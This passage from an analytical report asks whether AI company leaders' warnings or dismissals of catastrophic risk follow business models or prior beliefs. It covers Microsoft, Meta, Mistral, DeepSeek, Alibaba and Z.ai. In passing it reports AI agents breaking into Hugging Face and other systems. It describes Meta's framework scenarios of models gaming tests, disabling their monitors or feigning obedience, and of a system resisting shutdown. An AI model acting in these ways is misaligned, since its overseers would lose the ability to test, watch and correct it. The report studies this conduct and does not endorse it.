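Two interviews with Suleyman about the new team came out on the same morning. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), he told Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". When Fortune asked him about David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser and an opponent of heavy regulation, he said, "David's totally right, we should accelerate". He wanted both speed and limits in each interview, so he wasn't contradicting himself, but people who read only the Semafor interview might have come away with a very different idea of how worried he was from people who read only the Fortune one.

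Albergotti thinks the worry is genuine, because Suleyman was talking about these dangers long before ChatGPT. Albergotti also thinks it suits Microsoft. The company's business customers don't need superintelligence and would be happy with average intelligence that never makes serious errors in their accounts, so "AI under human control" describes both a safe system and a product they would buy. Goldman and Kahn call the humanist label a deliberate effort to contrast Microsoft with OpenAI and Meta. That would be differentiation, which means choosing a market position because rivals have taken another. Microsoft was entering the race late and needed a reason for people to notice its models.

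Suleyman was also concerned about AI that seems conscious. In August 2025 he had argued that companies should not build such systems, mainly because people would come to believe they were conscious and campaign for their rights. By September 2026 he was treating them as a control problem. He wrote that controlling a system which believes it may be conscious, and so entitled to rights and welfare, "may well be impossible", TimesLIVE reported. By his reasoning, a system that has learned from its training that it may have interests of its own might resist being switched off or interrupted, even if it isn't conscious.

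Suleyman aimed this at Anthropic, whose guiding document for Claude describes the model's moral status as deeply uncertain, and he asked developers to remove all such speculation from training documents. Anthropic competes with Microsoft, but Microsoft also sells Anthropic's models, so attacking Claude's training doesn't obviously help Microsoft's business. According to Financial Express, Suleyman said in the same month that the industry's warnings were neither over-alarmist nor self-interested.

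He was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in November 2026, when he said that AI improving AI made him "really, really nervous" (Abhijith, 2026, *Really, really nervous*). His job has probably narrowed. A year earlier he was helping to shape Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, but by October 2026 two other executives, Jacob Andreou and Charles Lamanna, were in charge of it (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*).

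Suleyman's message changed after he changed employers, but in the opposite direction from what the business-model explanation predicts. He called existential risk a distraction while at Inflection, an AI-only company, then became steadily more alarmed at Microsoft, an established one, and he counts as "warn" from November 2025. He remained interested in containment after the move, which fits the prior-beliefs explanation, but he already had a commercial stake in AI when he wrote the book. He may simply have changed his mind as the models improved. When he explained his concern in September 2026, he pointed to recent incidents, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

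### A company with something to gain from every message

Microsoft is a well-established company that made roughly $100 billion in profit in the year to June 2025, mostly from software and cloud computing. It also owns a large part of OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft put its stake at about 27%, worth some $135 billion.

Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft and OpenAI are also each other's customers and that their partnership, which lets Microsoft use OpenAI's intellectual property, runs until 2032. "So every day OpenAI does well, Microsoft does well," he said. But he didn't want to build Microsoft's cloud business around one AI developer, and Microsoft's products also use Anthropic's models, open-weight models and Microsoft's own. In November 2026 he announced that Meta's latest models were coming to Microsoft's cloud, according to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft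 Ignite 2026 Focuses on Building Complete Enterprise AI Stack* (2026).

These businesses would benefit from different messages about AI:

| Microsoft's business | How it earns money from AI | Message that would help it |
|---|---|---|
| Office and security software | Subscriptions and charges for use | AI is reliable and people stay in charge |
| Cloud computing | Rents out computers and sells access to many companies' models | Many companies can safely build and run AI |
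| Stake in OpenAI | Gains when OpenAI's value rises | The most advanced models are uniquely powerful |
| GitHub | Hosts developers' code, much of it open source, and sells a coding assistant | Governments should leave open source alone |
| Its own models | Licenses them to businesses, which can adapt them | Microsoft's AI is easier to control than its rivals' |

The sales version of the hype hypothesis fits Microsoft poorly, at least for its own products. Nadella said in the same interview that the company had too little computing capacity to meet demand and was turning some AI start-ups away, so it had little need to frighten people into wanting more AI. The table also shows that a commercial motive is easy to find for whatever someone at Microsoft says. Nadella's reassurance could be explained as protecting Office, and Suleyman's warnings as selling controllable models. Because commercial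 motives can explain both, that kind of explanation can't be tested on Microsoft alone.

*Open (For Business)* (2023), the paper on open AI by David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker that Lovely's reader quoted, argues more specifically that Microsoft could gain from both GitHub's lobbying and OpenAI's, though the two seemed to pull in different directions. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, needs open-source developers because they use its platform and their code helps train its coding assistant, so an exemption for open source protects its business. OpenAI wanted to keep models above a certain threshold closed, and only companies with enormous computing resources, such as those Microsoft supplied to OpenAI, could reach that threshold. In the passage quoted at Obsolete, they add that calling such models too dangerous to publish also advertises how powerful they are.

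They are persuasive about who benefits. The two positions are compatible, since a law could exempt ordinary open-source software while restricting the few largest models, and that law would suit Microsoft very well. That doesn't mean Microsoft arranged for its affiliates to say these things. It owns GitHub and can decide what GitHub tells lawmakers, but it has never had that kind of control over OpenAI. Altman also wrote about extinction four years before Microsoft first invested in his company.

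The paper is about openness, but the reader at Obsolete wondered whether Microsoft had played both sides on extinction too. If Microsoft had been happy to leave the warnings to OpenAI, Suleyman's essay is odd, because it put a warning about loss of control on Microsoft's own website. By then Microsoft was competing with OpenAI as well as profiting from it, so it may have wanted its own safety message. That would be another case of differentiation, which requires no coordination between affiliates.

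Microsoft's record is mixed, at least since that essay, so it doesn't belong on a list of companies that dismiss catastrophe. Lovely's broader argument still holds, because Nadella has not said outright that AI could end humanity, although he runs a company that would profit if such talk raised OpenAI's value. But the simple contrast between start-ups that warn and giants that dismiss the danger is wrong. At Google and Microsoft, the chief executives, Pichai and Nadella, reassure people, while Hassabis and Suleyman, senior AI leaders and two of DeepMind's three founders, warn them. Hassabis and Suleyman may have brought the habit of warning from DeepMind, or it may come from their jobs, since they spend their days on what the next models can do, while Pichai and Nadella also have search engines and office software to sell.

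## Meta before and after its change of AI leadership

Meta comes closer than any other company here to a before-and-after test. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, it brought in new people to run its AI work and stopped publishing the weights of its best models. Zuckerberg controlled the company throughout, and its main business was still advertising, which brought in $59 billion in one quarter, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. If Meta's message about catastrophic risk changed too, that business can't be the reason. The new staff and the closed models are both possible causes, and they came within months of each other. Their effects can be separated a little because Meta went back to publishing weights in August 2026 but kept the new staff.

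### Zuckerberg and Clegg before 2025

Zuckerberg doubted the danger of AI long before Meta had a large language model to give away. He tried to quieten Musk in 2014, and in 2016 he called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Facebook was already publishing AI research, but Meta didn't offer a large language model free for commercial use until it released Llama 2 in July 2023 (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*). So the open-weights explanation can't account for the origin of his doubts. Cade Metz's account of the 2014 meeting suggests that his motive was worry about lawmakers.

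By April 2024 Zuckerberg was conceding more. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that anyone who downloads a model can train away its safeguards, and asked what would stop such a person from getting help with smallpox. Zuckerberg admitted that people in bad faith would try. His general answer was that widely available AI protects everyone, because someone with a weak AI will have trouble breaking into a system defended by a stronger one. Patel asked what would happen if biological weapons didn't work like computer security. Zuckerberg said he wasn't sure that everything worked that way, and that the worry about bioweapons "makes a lot of sense". He suggested leaving certain knowledge out of a model's training.

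He was much less interested in AI that acts against its makers. When Patel asked about a model that lied to its developers, Zuckerberg talked about chatbots that make things up by mistake and people who spread misinformation. He contrasted "longer-term theoretical risks" with the real ones of today, and he thought a runaway increase in intelligence was unlikely because chips and energy would limit it. He said existential risk might be more interesting to talk about, but fraud and violence needed more of Meta's attention. His main worry was that an untrustworthy government or company would have a far stronger AI than anyone else. That is a serious fear, but it is also convenient for a company that publishes its models' weights, because publishing them is his remedy.

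Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, more bluntly called the discussion of existential risk a "moral panic", according to the Future of Life Institute. Clegg's job was to persuade governments, so his remark is better evidence of what Meta wanted them to think than of what anyone at the company believed.

Clegg counts as "dismiss", as does Zuckerberg in 2016. Zuckerberg counts as "mixed" from April 2024, more than a year before Meta changed its AI leadership or closed its models. But in 2024 he was answering a persistent interviewer and might not have raised the subject without being asked.

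### LeCun and the house cat

Yann LeCun gave the scientific case for dismissing the danger. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). In October 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* asked him whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, and he said that was "complete B.S.", TechSpot reported.

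LeCun's reasons were technical. He said that large language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, have no persistent memory, cannot reason or plan, and do not understand the physical world. He thinks people overrate chatbots because they are used to treating anyone who speaks fluently as intelligent. A cat can't speak, but it remembers things, plans a little and knows how objects behave. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that it was urgent to learn how to control AI much smarter than people, and LeCun replied that researchers should first have at least some idea of how to build a machine that could outthink a cat.

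LeCun does expect machines to reach human-level intelligence, but by some other route. His lecture at Columbia that October was about building them to be "steerable and safe" (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). He therefore disagrees with people like Shane Legg partly about timing. They want to know how to control a superintelligence before anyone builds one, while he thinks engineers can't make a machine safe until they know what kind it is.

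This view is reasonable if he is right about language models. But since October 2024, models have become much better at long tasks that need planning, and by July 2026 OpenAI's agents were capable of breaking into Hugging Face. His argument also does little to answer Patel's question about smallpox, because a model could help a murderer without understanding the physical world as well as a cat does.

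PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us* remarked that this attitude was to be expected from a company with so much at stake in AI. The remark fits LeCun's conclusion, but his reasons were awkward for Meta. While the company was spending billions of dollars on Llama, its chief AI scientist was telling a business newspaper that models of that type were dumber than a cat and would never lead to true general intelligence. Someone who only wanted to help Meta would have said that its AI was powerful and safe.

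### Why Meta gave its models away

Zuckerberg usually calls Meta's models open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, objected in July 2023 that Llama 2 didn't qualify because Meta restricted how people could use it, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*. "Open weights" is more accurate. Zuckerberg's basic commercial argument was that giving models away doesn't undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta doesn't depend on selling them.

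He told Patel that Meta hoped to lower its own costs in return. It expected to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI, perhaps more than a hundred billion, so it would save billions if outside developers found a way to run its models 10% more cheaply. Something similar had happened when Facebook published the designs of its servers and data centres. Manufacturers adopted them as a standard, production rose and prices fell.

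Zuckerberg was also frustrated that Apple had repeatedly refused to let Meta launch features on iPhones, and he didn't want the owners of a few closed models to have the same power over what Meta could build. Meta also wanted a share of the revenue when big cloud companies resold Llama, though Zuckerberg didn't know whether it would amount to much.

Doubters thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the market by giving everybody a powerful model, according to AFP's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (The Star, 2024). That motive is compatible with what Zuckerberg said. A free model from Meta hurts OpenAI, which has to charge for its own, and costs Meta comparatively little.

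He was candid about when the strategy would stop working. When Patel asked whether he would give away a model that had cost $10 billion to develop, he said he would, "as long as it's helping us". If the model itself became the product, giving it away would turn what Meta sold into a commodity. He also said he hadn't promised to publish everything and would keep a model closed if its abilities changed so much that publishing it seemed irresponsible. Because he had given both a commercial and a safety reason to stop, it would be hard to tell later which one he had acted on.

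### New leaders and a closed model

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for nearly half of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's AI work. It also hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Apple, offering some hundreds of millions of dollars, according to VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg says developing superintelligence is now in sight*. Many of the researchers it hired came from companies where people routinely talked about losing control of AI. LeCun left that November.

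A few months before he joined Meta, Wang co-wrote a paper about catastrophe with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. They called superintelligence "inescapably a matter of national security" and warned that rogue actors could use it to make biological weapons and attack critical infrastructure. They expected rival countries to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that came close to dominance.

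The paper doesn't quite count as evidence of Wang's prior beliefs, because he already had a large commercial stake in AI. His company, Scale AI, worked for the American military and stood to gain if the US government treated AI as a weapon. But he was clearly interested in the subject before he joined Meta.

A few weeks after hiring him, Zuckerberg published a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably. He also wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released as open source. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that the company might publish less.

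Muse Spark, the first model from the new team, came out in April 2026 with closed weights. *Life After Llama* explains the decision commercially, since selling access to the model would let Meta compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Zuckerberg had told Patel that giving models away would be a harder decision in that situation. Meta therefore had a sufficient commercial reason to close its models, though it may also have had new fears about them.

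The closed period was short, and it never became a general policy:

| Model | Date | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Published, with restrictions on use |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Between April and August 2026 | Closed; outside developers can use the model through Meta's servers |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Published |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | On sale by August 2026 | Closed at first; Meta said in August that it planned to publish them |

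Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's most advanced model on the market when the company announced that plan, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). If Meta had withheld Muse Spark's weights mainly because the model was too capable to release safely, it would be odd to promise the weights of a better model four months later. Meta's safety testing could have improved in the meantime, but the commercial explanation is simpler.

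### Loss of control enters the safety framework

The Future of Life Institute has only weak evidence for its finding that Meta now puts more emphasis on catastrophic risk. Its index quotes Wang's paper, which he wrote before he joined Meta, and two remarks he has made since. In one he said that people won't trust Meta with a personal AI unless it behaves responsibly. In the other he urged people to take superintelligence seriously and rebuild their other assumptions around it. Neither mentions catastrophe. His later warning that humanity may lose control of AI that improves itself is much better evidence, but the index doesn't quote it.

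The institute relies mainly on Meta's revised safety framework, although the institute's own definition excludes such frameworks from this part of the index. Meta's earlier framework already dealt with catastrophic outcomes. It followed commitments that Meta signed in May 2024, when LeCun was its chief AI scientist and the company was publishing its best models. The revision did add a section on loss of control to those on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons.

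Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system with significant power in the world, and have no feasible way to recover that ability. Meta doesn't try to list the disasters that could follow. It looks for the failures that would probably have to come first:

- **Loss of the ability to judge a model before release.** AI development might speed up until new abilities appear faster than Meta can test for them. A model might also recognise a test and behave better during it.
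- **Loss of the ability to watch a model in use.** A model might disable the software that monitors it, or learn to look obedient whenever it is being monitored.

In a footnote, Meta says it assumes that "catastrophic harm would eventually materialize" if an AI system stopped performing as intended in such a situation. Two years earlier, Zuckerberg had treated the possibility of a model deceiving its developers as theoretical.

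Under this framework, Wang, as chief AI officer, supervises the tests and decides with the director of alignment and risk whether a model is ready. Meta promises not to deploy a model that could contribute substantially to a catastrophe until safeguards have reduced the risk. The rules are stricter for open weights because testers must assume that an attacker can retrain the model, so the same model could pass as a closed release and fail as an open one. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says that the company tested the model for all three kinds of catastrophe and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* repeats the exercise for that version.

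Not all of this should be credited to the new staff or the closed models. Google DeepMind also added misalignment to its framework, without changing its chief executive or its practice of keeping its best models closed. The Future of Life Institute notes that several companies expanded their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Meta might well have added the section even if LeCun had stayed. The reviewers counted Meta's provisions on loss of control among the industry's constructive attempts but called those attempts "entirely inadequate", and they gave the company a D+ overall.

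### "So filled with doom"

Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) reports that Meta launched an advertising campaign against dystopian views of AI in July 2026, with a video that invited viewers to call the company optimists and dreamers. Paid advertising is good evidence of what a company thinks will help it. Meta was selling access to a closed model at the time and could have presented its control over the model as a safety feature, as the open-weights explanation suggests, but it chose an optimistic message instead.

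On 10 August, with the release of Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg published a much longer letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) summarised it as a call to put advanced AI in the hands of billions of people. Zuckerberg wrote that he was surprised that many AI developers' talk was "so filled with doom", and that he didn't understand why anyone who believed AI would eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. His puzzlement is understandable, though Amodei's answer is that others will build it anyway.

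Further on, he discusses existential risk and the control of superintelligence at length and describes how things could go wrong. Once AI can improve itself, he says, any company that doesn't give it a lot of computing power to do so will fall behind. The AI might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. A system with a small share of the world's computers could then outstrip everyone else combined and become "the singular superintelligence we fear". In 2024 he had doubted the runaway case because energy and chips were scarce, but here he describes a way around that limit.

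His remedy is a balance of power, in which many AI systems serving different people and companies keep one another in check. He argues that if everybody has a superintelligent lawyer, no one has an unfair advantage in court, and if everybody has AI that finds security flaws, people will fix them faster than criminals can use them. He wants Meta and others to build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while people direct most of the machines. An AI that sets its own goals would then not necessarily be harmful, in his view, even if its goals conflict with those of many people.

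This remedy is weakest in the most dangerous case, where one self-improving system outgrows all the others combined. The others couldn't restrain it, so Zuckerberg has to hope that several companies develop such systems at about the same time. He also argues that people will only adopt personal agents they can trust, so once billions of people use them, developers will have solved the problem of aligning AI with its users' interests. But people adopt products that work well in daily life, and their satisfaction is weak evidence of how a system would behave with far more power.

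Biological weapons are also a problem for the lawyer analogy, as Patel had pointed out, and Zuckerberg partly conceded this in 2024. He was less worried in the letter, where he wrote that bad actors had been able to make harmful compounds for decades but had rarely caused significant trouble, and that if harmful examples began to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". He preferred restricting dangerous materials to restricting knowledge. But Meta could adjust very little after a first attack if the model's weights were already public.

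Zuckerberg also warns in the letter that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible they claim to be. The description fits Anthropic, which had withheld Claude Mythos from general release that spring, though he doesn't name it. This warning suits Meta at least as well as Anthropic's warnings suit Anthropic, because it makes Meta's business plan sound like protection against disaster. Altman had drawn much the same contrast between his own company and Anthropic, so Zuckerberg's warning may be another case of differentiation.

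Fortune (2026) reported that Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, said Meta had chosen a path of "human replacement and disempowerment", and that he called on governments to arrange a pause.

### Which change moved the message

If closing its models had made Meta more willing to talk about danger, reopening them should have made it less willing. That is roughly what happened with misuse. In July 2025, as Meta moved toward a closed model, Zuckerberg said safety concerns would limit what it published. In August 2026, on the day Meta resumed publishing open models, he argued that restricting people's access to AI could itself be dangerous.

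The prediction fails for loss of control, because his longest discussion of it was in the letter that announced the return to open weights. Meta's framework suggests a reason: the company thinks misuse is more likely once other people have a model, but that it could lose control of a model just as easily before release. A company that publishes weights can therefore warn about loss of control without implying that publishing adds to the danger, but a warning about biological weapons does imply that. The open-weights explanation may still be right in a narrower form, that such companies play down the dangers that publishing makes worse.

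The new staff explain more of what outsiders noticed. Meta lost LeCun, a chief scientist who called the danger nonsense, and gained Wang, a chief AI officer who takes it seriously. Its best-known AI expert now says nearly the opposite of what his predecessor said, without anyone having had to change his mind. Wang counts as "warn" from 2025, and LeCun as "dismiss" for his whole time at Meta. The company itself moves from "dismiss", when Clegg spoke for it, to "mixed" with the August letter.

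Zuckerberg's views changed less, and he remains "mixed". Wang may have influenced him, since Wang's warning is about self-improving AI. But Zuckerberg may also have been responding to what he saw at Meta, where he believed by the summer of 2025 that the company's systems were starting to improve themselves. He hired Wang when Meta was behind its rivals and needed someone to help it catch up, so the appointment is weak evidence of his views on extinction. He was still resisting calls for a slowdown in September 2026.

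LeCun's statements since leaving Meta are a partial check on whether he had been speaking for the company. He left to start a company that builds AI on different principles, and the French publication Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still considered large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has therefore kept the technical view behind his dismissal of catastrophe warnings. He now has a new interest in expressing that view, because his company needs investors who doubt language models. But he was already expressing it in 2024, when he worked for Meta and it embarrassed the company.

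## Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, companies that publish model weights

Meta went back and forth on open weights within a few months. Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba publish weights more consistently, so the open-weights explanation should fit them best. If it is correct, none of them should warn of catastrophe, but Peng Zhang, who runs Z.ai, has done so.

### Why a warning would cost them more

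If a government decided that advanced models could help somebody make a plague, or could escape human control, it would probably require developers to watch for dangerous use, cut off the users responsible, and withdraw any model that turned out to be unsafe. Anthropic or OpenAI could comply at some expense. A developer can't do any of these things once it has published a model's weights, so it would have to stop publishing any model the government considered dangerous, which could end its way of doing business.

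Rules about ordinary harms don't have this effect. If a bank uses a model to turn down loan applicants unfairly, a regulator can punish the bank, no matter who trained the model. Developers that publish weights therefore do better if lawmakers worry about how people use AI rather than what a model can do.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, was arguing for that division by December 2023. In *Open Models (w/ Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (w/ Stefano Ermon)* (Midha, Mensch and Ermon, 2024), he says that a language model is a neutral mathematical tool, much like a programming language, and that there is no point in regulating it because people can use it for good or ill. His interviewer worked for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in Mistral.

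Mistral also needs open weights to find customers. Mensch explained in TIME's *Mistral AI's CEO on Microsoft and Europe’s AI Ecosystem* that developers start with the free models and later pay for Mistral's platform or for better models that it keeps closed. Some customers run the software on their own machines, which Mensch described as deploying the technology "in places where we stop having control". He meant this as a selling point, but people who fear catastrophe see that loss of control as the problem.

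### Mensch's reasons for dismissing the danger

Mensch was a research scientist at DeepMind before he founded Mistral with two researchers from Meta. Working at DeepMind evidently doesn't lead everyone to warn of catastrophe, although Mensch was an employee there and Hassabis and Suleyman were founders.

Mensch's best-known reason for dismissing the danger is that he doesn't believe in AGI. He called other technology leaders' interest in it "very religious" and said that as a strong atheist he didn't share it, according to Hogg (2024), *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*. This is a poor argument because it concerns the people who believe in AGI rather than the technology. Mistral's position has also changed since. In May 2026 his co-founder Guillaume Lample, the company's chief scientist, said AGI or superintelligence would probably arrive very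 soon, according to tportal's *Šef europskog AI diva proturječi Papi*. The same article reports that Mensch is convinced Europe must develop and use it for its own security. He continued to dismiss the danger, so he must have had other reasons.

One of them was lack of evidence. In a 2024 interview with the investor Elad Gil, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, Mensch called the discussion of existential risk "ill defined" and said it had little scientific evidence behind it, including for the claim that language models can help people make biological weapons. Asking for evidence is reasonable, and better evidence could in principle change his mind. Waiting for it is much safer for a company with closed models, which can withdraw a model once the evidence arrives. If someone proved that a published model could help make a plague, copies would already be on computers all over the world.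 Mensch also went much further than saying the evidence was thin, telling TIME the same year, "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models."

By autumn 2026, AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and he had to respond. He told CNBC in September that agents with a lot of tools "can go and do things that you do not expect" and that companies need ways to contain them (Constantin, *'A cover for the negligence'*, 2026). He added that Mistral supplies its business customers with systems to monitor their agents. In October he told the radio station France Inter that poor design and supervision had caused the incidents, and that AI is still software running on physical machines that its operators can disconnect (ABC Color, *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA*, 2026).

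These statements are consistent, because Mensch accepts that agents misbehave and denies only that they could escape human control. But the person who can switch a model off is whoever is running it, and once Mistral has published the weights, that is often someone else. His reassurance works best for closed models on the developer's own servers, which are the kind his rivals sell. Each user of a published model could still switch off their own copy, which would be enough if the failures were small and the users careful, but not if a user wanted the model to do harm. His older comparison to a programming language is also less convincing now, because agents can do things their users didn't expect and a programming language doesn't.

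Mensch told *Le Monde* in February 2026 that warnings of extreme risk are often "distraction tactics", and that the biggest near-term risk is AI's influence on how people think and vote, according to the Future of Life Institute. He also said that large companies use exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that would shut out smaller competitors. In June he accused his American rivals of fear marketing meant to stop others catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). In his October interview, he said the main risk was that two or three companies would end up controlling the technology.

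He therefore holds both the distraction version and the capture version of the hype hypothesis, and he competes with the companies he accuses. He may be right about their motives, but he has an equally obvious one, because if political influence and monopoly are the main dangers, a strong European company that publishes its model weights is a large part of the answer. When he warned businesses that summer against depending on closed models, The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat* found his arguments valid but added that he was "arguing his own book".

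Mensch does take one kind of misuse seriously. In May 2026 he told a French commission of inquiry that modern models can find security flaws, suggest ways to exploit them and orchestrate attacks, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*. He claimed that Mistral's models could find the same flaws as Claude Mythos. The open-weights explanation predicts that he would play this danger down, because criminals can download published models too. But he was arguing that France shouldn't let Mythos scan its army's code, and the French armed forces had agreed to use Mistral's models. Claiming a dangerous ability helped Mistral with that customer, much as the sales version of the hype hypothesis would predict.

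Security flaws do not count as catastrophic risk, so Mensch is classed as "dismiss" from 2024 onwards. Mistral is classed as "silent" until September 2026. That month, according to Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026), it accused some developers of using calls for regulation to strengthen their market position.

### How much Mistral resembles Anthropic

The two companies have similar origins and business models. Researchers who had left larger AI developers founded both. Both work only on AI, depend on outside investors and sell mainly to businesses. When asked in 2024 whether Mistral was profitable, Mensch answered "Of course not". By October 2026 Mistral had announced that it was raising another €3 billion, according to ABC Color.

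The business-model explanation predicts that Amodei and Mensch will both warn of catastrophe, but they say nearly opposite things. The most obvious commercial difference between their companies is that Mistral publishes weights, so this contrast is the best single piece of evidence for the open-weights explanation.

But the companies also differ in other ways, most of all in size. Atlantico's *Mistral lève des milliards* (2026) discussed a possible valuation for Mistral of $20 billion in June, about a hundredth of the valuation investors were expected to give Anthropic a few months later. In July The Decoder judged that Mistral couldn't really compete with the best American models on performance. If warnings impress investors only when they come from a leading company, Mistral would gain little from issuing one. The business-model explanation could then still hold, but only for the leading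 AI-only companies.

That defence of the hype explanation has a weakness, because Mensch tells people that Mistral is close to the leading companies. He said in September that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that his next model would close the gap "very significantly". If he can claim that his models are nearly as capable, he could also claim that they are nearly as dangerous, but he doesn't.

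Mistral's market may matter more than its size. Manufacturers are its largest group of customers, and its partners include Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, according to DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*. It also competes with cheap Chinese models. The German search engine Ecosia dropped Mistral for Chinese models and said the switch halved its costs and improved performance. Mistral therefore can't rely on having the best or the cheapest model, and its selling point for European buyers is independence from the United States and China.

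Mistral does frighten its audience, but with the prospect of having too little AI, which helps it sell independence. Mensch warns that the United States and China might restrict exports of AI, and Lample said people could only imagine how bad things would be if Europe had no access to superintelligence. A supporter of the hype hypothesis could say that every company advertises the fear its own product relieves. This describes both Mistral and Anthropic quite well but, as with Microsoft, the same explanation would have fitted almost anything else they might have said.

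### DeepSeek, Alibaba and silence under state control

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, hardly ever speaks in public. As of November 2025, his last public appearance had been a meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping, in February, according to *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* (Thorbecke, 2025). Beijing had told DeepSeek not to engage with the media without approval, according to a Reuters report cited by the Future of Life Institute.

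That November, DeepSeek spoke at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which the Chinese government organises. It was the company's first public appearance in almost a year, according to RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025). Chen Deli, a senior researcher, said he was "extremely positive about the technology" but viewed its possible impact on society negatively, according to Gizmodo's *I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively*. He expected AI to start replacing some work within five to ten years and to take over most of it within ten to twenty, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference*. He said technology companies would then have to act as society's "defenders".

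These remarks show that someone from DeepSeek could speak gloomily about AI at an official event, though remarks about jobs don't count as a warning of catastrophic risk. Thorbecke thought the speaker had touched on a subject Beijing had spent years trying to suppress. Officials may have approved the speech, or he may have gone further than they expected.

We can normally infer a little about what a person believes from their silence, because someone who is frightened is more likely to speak up. We can infer much less when a government decides who may speak. Liang would probably say nothing in public whether he feared extinction or thought the idea ridiculous. He also has ordinary reasons to keep quiet, since most companies never mention catastrophe. DeepSeek's record fits the open-weights explanation, but it would look the same if that explanation were false.

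Alibaba provides even less evidence, because neither the company nor its leaders say much about the subject. Both commercial explanations predict that Alibaba would stay quiet, since it is an established company that publishes weights. It is also Chinese, but the reported instruction about the media concerned DeepSeek, and it is only a guess that Alibaba's managers received a similar one. Liang, Chen, DeepSeek and Alibaba all count as "silent".

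### Z.ai and the price of a signature

Z.ai works under the same government and also publishes weights, but Zhang signed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. The company's chief scientist, Tang Jie, has also acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks and to align superintelligent systems, according to the Future of Life Institute. Z.ai was the only Chinese developer among the five companies whose answers to the institute's 2026 questionnaire appear in its index. So state control doesn't stop every Chinese AI company from discussing these risks, and it probably constrains DeepSeek more, which became world-famous in early 2025.

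Zhang is the main counterexample to the open-weights explanation, but how strong a counterexample he is depends on how much he stood to lose by signing. In some ways he stood to lose very little. The statement was not binding and called for a general prohibition, so Zhang wasn't offering to stop while his competitors carried on, and he could have released another model the next day without breaking a promise. A ban might even have helped Z.ai, because it would stop the leading American companies from moving on to superintelligence while a company behind them could keep improving until it reached the same limit. Musk was in a similar position when he signed the 2023 letter.

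On the other hand, Mensch and Liang could have signed for the same reason, and neither did. If signing had no downside and helped companies that are behind, more of their leaders should have signed. Signing is also awkward for an AI executive to explain to investors or to officials who want China to lead. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, who warn far more often than he does, did not sign. His signature is therefore modest evidence of real concern. It would be stronger evidence if Z.ai had said anything similar as a company or had held back a model.

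Someone can also sign such a statement and publish weights without contradiction, because they can fear superintelligence and still think today's models are safe to give away. Meta's record suggested a narrower form of the open-weights explanation, in which companies that publish weights play down misuse but feel freer to discuss loss of control. Zhang fits this pattern. Mensch doesn't fit it well, because he rejects warnings about loss of control too and speaks most openly about cyberattacks, which published weights can make easier.

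Zhang counts as "warn" from October 2025. Tang is "mixed", because he has said only a little about the subject, and Z.ai as a company is "silent".

### The beliefs may have come first

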